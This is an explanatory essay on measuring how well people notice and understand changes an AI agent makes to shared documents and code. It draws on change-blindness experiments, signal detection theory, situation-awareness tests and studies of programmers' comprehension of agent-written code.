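People usually notice a change as it happens, because sudden movement draws the eye. Without that movement, they have to compare what they see with what they remember, and they remember much less detail than they think. Psychologists call the resulting failure to notice changes *change blindness*.

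In the 1990s, Ronald Rensink and colleagues alternated two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them. The blank hid the flicker at the place that had changed, and people often needed many alternations to find a difference that was obvious once they knew about it. Without the blank, people found the difference almost at once. Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin got a similar result outdoors. While an experimenter was asking a pedestrian for directions, two people carried a door between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place. About half the pedestrians kept giving directions without noticing.

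A lawyer who read the refund policy on Monday and reopens it on Wednesday doesn't see "30 days" change to "14 days". The two-day gap hides the change, as the blank screen did in Rensink and colleagues' experiment, and the new number looks as normal as the old one did. The lawyer can notice the change only by remembering the old number. People in the experiment were also slower to find changes in parts of the picture they considered less important, so a colleague may be slow to spot an altered footnote.

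These experiments used photographs and strangers, so their error rates don't carry over to documents. But they do explain why a highlight or diff helps, since it replaces the movement that the reader missed. People also tend to overestimate how many such changes they would notice, so their answers to "Would you have spotted this?" are unreliable.

### How do false alarms change the score?

The most direct way to test whether people noticed changes is to give them the current document without its history and ask them to mark what has changed since they last read it. The test has to include unchanged passages, because otherwise someone could get a perfect score by marking everything.

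Suppose the lawyer reads a policy with 40 passages, of which the agent changed 20. The lawyer marks 15 of the changed passages and 3 of the unchanged ones. The hit rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 3/20, or 15%. *Signal detection theory*, which grew out of work on radar, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

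The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under it to the left. Here z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.15) is −1.04, so d′ = 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.71.

The theory assumes that every passage seems unfamiliar to some degree, and that the reader marks those above a certain threshold. d′ is how much more unfamiliar changed passages seem than unchanged ones on average, measured in standard deviations. A reader who can't tell them apart has a d′ of zero, however many passages they mark. The table adds two of the lawyer's colleagues.

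| Reader | Changed passages marked | Unchanged passages marked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.76 |
| Lawyer | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1.71 |
| Accountant | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.64 |

The manager had the highest hit rate, but marked most of the document, including 14 passages that nobody had changed. The accountant had the lowest hit rate, but can tell changed passages from unchanged ones nearly as well as the lawyer can, and wants to be surer before marking one. The manager needs a better way to see changes, whereas the accountant may only need to be told that a false alarm does little harm.

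Forty passages are too few for firm conclusions about one person. The lawyer's true d′ could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.6, and the gap between the lawyer and the manager could be due to chance. A perfect score is also a problem because z(1) is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a mark to each count and one passage to each total.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure how useful someone's marks will be in ordinary work, where most passages haven't changed. In a document with 200 passages and only four changes, a reader with the lawyer's rates would find three changes but also mark about 29 unchanged passages, so only about one mark in eleven would be right.

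### Can we test people while they work?

A marking test suits someone who comes back to finished work. For someone who is watching an agent, researchers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for pilots. The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment and blanks the screens. The pilot then answers questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's data.

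In the shop, the experimenter would pause the agent, hide the manager's screen and ask which file the agent was editing, whether the edit affected existing orders and what the agent would do next. The experimenter would check some of the manager's answers against the session log and could check the rest with the billing engineer.

Endsley says the first pause should come at least three to five minutes into the session, so that people have time to form a picture of the situation, and no two pauses should come within a minute of each other. Endsley also says the experimenter should draw the questions at random from a set that covers everything the person needs to know. If every question were about billing, the manager would start watching the billing code instead of the templates.

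The pauses themselves could change how people work. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions in total. Neither the pauses nor the expectation of a pause significantly changed how many enemy aircraft they shot down or how often they were shot down themselves, though six people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT, which pauses the work to ask people questions about it, had the most evidence of validity, though much of that evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who created it. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected to find in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. A rival method that asks questions without pausing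 the work did so in 64%. These figures may understate how sensitive both methods are, because they count every failure to find an expected difference as a miss, even if the difference didn't exist.

Moens and colleagues are more doubtful about the alternatives. Eye tracking records only what people look at, so it covers just the first of Endsley's three levels, and workload and emotion also affect the results. Performance is a poor measure of awareness because many other things influence it. Self-ratings seem to reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness, and people who have just succeeded at a task may rate their awareness too highly.

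Measurements of awareness can depend on the method used. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon compared three methods on the same planning task: questions during pauses, ratings afterwards, and interviews. The three sets of results didn't correlate significantly with each other, and only the answers given during pauses correlated with how well people did the task.

### Oemig's test for groupware

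SAGAT takes a lot of preparation because someone has to write questions for each kind of work. In *The Standardized Coordination Task Assessment (SCTA)*, Oemig (2022) adapted it for groupware by giving every group the same simple task. Members count the letters in a shared text, such as all the As and then all the Bs, and type in their results. To avoid counting the same letter twice, they have to keep track of what the others have done.

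The software interrupts them several times, usually at least three, and asks each person questions of four types:

- who counted a letter that this person counted;
- who counted a letter that someone else counted;
- whether anyone has counted a certain letter, when this person did;
- whether anyone has counted a certain letter, when someone else did.

The software can also ask what the group should count next. It writes the questions from the results people have typed in, so it already has the right answers. It records how quickly each person answers and whether the answer is correct. Fast, correct answers are "ideal" and slow, correct ones are "inefficient". Slow, wrong answers are "ineffective" and fast, wrong ones are "illusive". Illusive answers are the most worrying for a team that works with agents, because someone who is quickly and confidently wrong about a template has no reason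 to check it.

In one experiment, 24 people worked in pairs to count letters. Some had a display that showed what their partner was counting and had finished, some had a display that divided the letters between them, and the rest had no help. People whose display divided the letters answered 95% of the questions about what to do next correctly, compared with 70% for those who could see their partner's activity and 25% for those without help. But they were slower and more often wrong about what had already happened, and some disliked not being able to see what their partner was doing. All three groups counted about the same number of letters, so measuring output alone would have missed these differences. Counting finished tickets likewise doesn't measure whether anyone knows what is in them.

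A smaller test shows why the timing of the questions matters. Four people answered questions in the middle of the task, at the end, after 30 minutes and after two hours. At the end, they still knew who had counted what, though they had forgotten many of the totals. After two hours, they had forgotten nearly everything. Oemig argues that a questionnaire after the task is therefore likely to miss this kind of knowledge. For a team with an agent, how quickly people forget is also worth measuring, because the lead may need the knowledge days later.

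Counting letters is very different from editing a refund policy, and the method so far covers only people working at the same time. An agent would also finish the counting almost immediately. The automatic questions carry over best. Software could use the log of the refund run to ask the lead "Has anyone changed template 7 since Monday?" and "Who?", and include questions about templates that nobody had changed. It should also accept "I don't know" as an answer, which some of Oemig's participants asked for, because a forced guess can be mistaken for knowledge.

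### What do people understand of code an agent wrote for them?

Someone can recall that a file changed and still not understand the change. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game based on tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

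Half the students had an agent that edited their files. It showed its edits as diffs, which the students could accept or reject, and gave a summary of what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

The students had 50 minutes for the game. They then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only whatever snippets the questions included. After that, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot. Nobody had told them about the questions or the second task in advance, which makes the test more realistic because people who expect an exam read more carefully.

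The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they did worse on most of the questions.

| Type of question | Correct, with agent | Correct, with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

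The simple averages are about 67% and 84%. The gap is widest in the second row, where the students with the agent did little better at recognising their own code than the 50% they would get by guessing. That row tests memory more than understanding, and people are bound to recognise code more easily if they typed it. But the gap is also large in the third row, which tests whether students knew what the code was for, and people need to know that to maintain it.

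The last row shows no real difference. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their website behaves. If the second explanation is right, a team should decide which kind of understanding it needs. For example, the shop's manager needs to know what happens to a customer who paid 20 days ago, but doesn't need to recognise the billing code.

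On the second task, the two groups did about equally well, possibly because two effects cancelled out. In a statistical model of the results, starting from better code raised the agent group's scores by about 18 percentage points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. The researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the levels of comprehension, so this explanation is less certain than the comprehension scores.

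### Did careful review help?

The students with the agent reviewed its edits in different ways. Some accepted them file by file. Others clicked "Accept All", changed or rejected the edits by hand, or sent their next request, which accepted the edits automatically. The table shows how each group did on the questions and on a web programming quiz they took before the study. Students who used more than one method appear in more than one row.

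| Review method | Students | Comprehension | Earlier quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 78% | 71% |
| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Changed or rejected edits | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted automatically with the next request | 6 | 62% | 60% |

Students who reviewed each file scored 16 points higher on comprehension, but the study can't show that reviewing caused the difference. The students weren't assigned to a method, and those who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the quiz scores, but these students may also have been more careful or more interested. The groups were also small, with seven people in one and six in the other. The result justifies running an experiment before requiring everyone to click through every file. Students who reviewed each file still scored lower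 than the average student with the chatbot.

The six students who asked the agent for an explanation averaged 64% on the questions, slightly less than those who pasted in the task's requirements. They may have asked because they were already confused.

The study has other limits. All the participants were students, and GPT-4.1 is far behind the agents of late 2026. A better agent might write clearer code, or it might give people even less reason to read it. Each student also worked alone on code they had requested, which makes them more like the shop's manager than its other four members. The lawyer and the help-desk lead neither wrote the request nor watched the edits, so they would probably understand less, but we can't tell from this study how much less.

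### Why is self-reported understanding not enough?

The students in that study judged how well they understood their code fairly accurately. Their ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores. Some of that link may come from pooling the two groups, since the chatbot group had both higher ratings and higher scores.

Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su (2025) began with self-ratings in *Code Semantic Zooming*, then decided they needed more. Their system, CodeZoom, adds a layer of pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program with its conditions and loops marked. Users can ask for more detail on one line or step back to a broader view. They can also edit the outline, and the agent changes the code to match.

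Twenty-six master's students used both CodeZoom and Claude Code alone, the coding agent that CodeZoom runs on. With each, they wrote the puzzle game 2048 and added a feature to an existing program. They rated their understanding 5.50 out of 7 with CodeZoom and 3.35 with Claude Code.

After the first week, the researchers began asking two questions about the code at the end of each condition, because people's ratings can differ from what they understand. One asked which algorithm the game's automatic player used, and the other asked where the existing program looked for a setting if the user didn't supply it. Each had eight possible answers. The remaining 16 students got 18 of 32 answers right with CodeZoom and 3 of 32 with Claude Code.

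Both measures favoured CodeZoom, so the ratings correctly showed which tool was better, but they were a much poorer guide to how much people knew. With Claude Code, the students did no better than random guessing, which would give 4 correct answers out of 32. Yet their average rating was only a little below the middle of the scale, which would suggest partial understanding.

Two questions are a narrow test, and someone could understand the overall structure of a program without knowing either answer. The first round of questions may also have taught students what to look for in the second. Ba and colleagues checked this by comparing only each student's first condition, with eight students in each group. Students still averaged 1.25 correct answers out of two with CodeZoom and 0.13 with Claude Code.

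The students also succeeded more often at the feature task with CodeZoom (89% compared with 59%), though they found it more mentally demanding. Understanding and action improved together, which didn't happen in the study by Balepur and colleagues. This may be because the students with CodeZoom used what they understood to direct the agent.

The wording of a self-report question can also bias the answers. The first version of one item asked people whether they felt in control with CodeZoom, "as opposed to having Claude make all decisions for me". All ten people who saw it agreed. The researchers realised that this wording invited agreement and replaced it with a neutral choice between the two tools. Of the 16 people who answered the new version, 15 still chose CodeZoom.

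Self-ratings are worth collecting as a measure of confidence. Comparing them with test answers shows who is confident but wrong, which neither measure can show alone.

### A study of a real team

None of these experiments followed a team for weeks as it shared its work with an agent. A study could do so with *seeded changes*, small edits that the researchers plan in advance and ask the agent to make along with its normal work. In the shop, the agent might change the greeting in a template from "Hello" to "Hi", swap two steps that can be done in either order, or tell staff to use the other of two identical label printers.

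Team members would agree beforehand to take part, knowing that some harmless edits would appear but not which ones or when. Someone outside the team would keep a list of these edits and reverse any that caused trouble. The researchers would also randomly vary how people hear about the changes, for instance with a diff for some runs and a short summary for others.

They would test half of the changes after a day and the other half after a week. Each change should appear in only one test, because a question about the greeting on Wednesday would remind people of it the following Tuesday. The five members would take the test separately but at the same time, so they couldn't compare answers. The order of the steps matters, since some of them reveal the changes:

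1. Check whether anyone mentioned or questioned the change before the test.
2. Set a short task, such as printing a label, and see whether the person follows the new instruction.
3. Ask the person to mark changed passages in a document that also contains unchanged ones.
4. Ask what the changes mean for their work.
5. Ask which notices they remember and how confident they are in their answers.

Each person would get a d′ for noticing and separate scores for the other steps. The team's score would be the share of changes that at least one person noticed. Moens and colleagues similarly distinguish a team's combined awareness from the overlap between its members' awareness. Combined awareness is enough to catch a typo, but if an agent changes the refund period, everyone who answers customers has to know about it.

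### Do five readers catch more than one?

If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of noticing a change, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five people and a 30% chance each, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. By this calculation, light reading by several people looks like a good substitute for careful reading by one.

The formula fails when people miss the same things. Suppose half the changes are in places everyone looks, where each person has a 55% chance of noticing a change, and half are in places everyone assumes are fine, where the chance is 5%. The average is still 30%, but a team of five will catch 98% of the first kind and only 23% of the second, or about 60% overall. If all five rely on the same summary and never open the documents, the team catches only what the summary mentions, so the other four readers add almost nothing.

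People may also read less carefully because they know that others are reading. If this lowers each person's chance of catching a change from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one of five readers catches it is 41%, even if they are otherwise independent. That is only 11 percentage points higher than for one person who thinks nobody else is reading.

The study could measure these effects by comparing the team's actual score with the score the formula predicts from its members' scores. If the formula predicts 83% and the team catches 60% of the changes, its members are missing many of the same ones. Giving each person a different part of the work to check might then help more than adding a sixth reader.

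The team's score also needs a correction for false alarms. If five people each independently mark 15% of the unchanged passages, together they will mark about 56% of them. A team could therefore seem to notice nearly every change only because its members together marked nearly every passage.

One team would not provide enough data. If its members caught 24 of 40 seeded changes, the true rate could plausibly be between 45% and 75%. With many more changes, people would learn to hunt for them, so it would be better to recruit more teams and seed a few changes a week in each team's work. People who know they are in a study will probably look harder than usual, so the measured rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

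Harmless changes may also be easier to miss than important ones, because people have less reason to care about them. The researchers should therefore track the agent's real edits as well, including any mistakes the team finds later, and record how long it took someone to notice each one and whom that person told. If the accountant notices the new refund period but tells nobody, the team's score goes up, but the help desk keeps sending the wrong reply.
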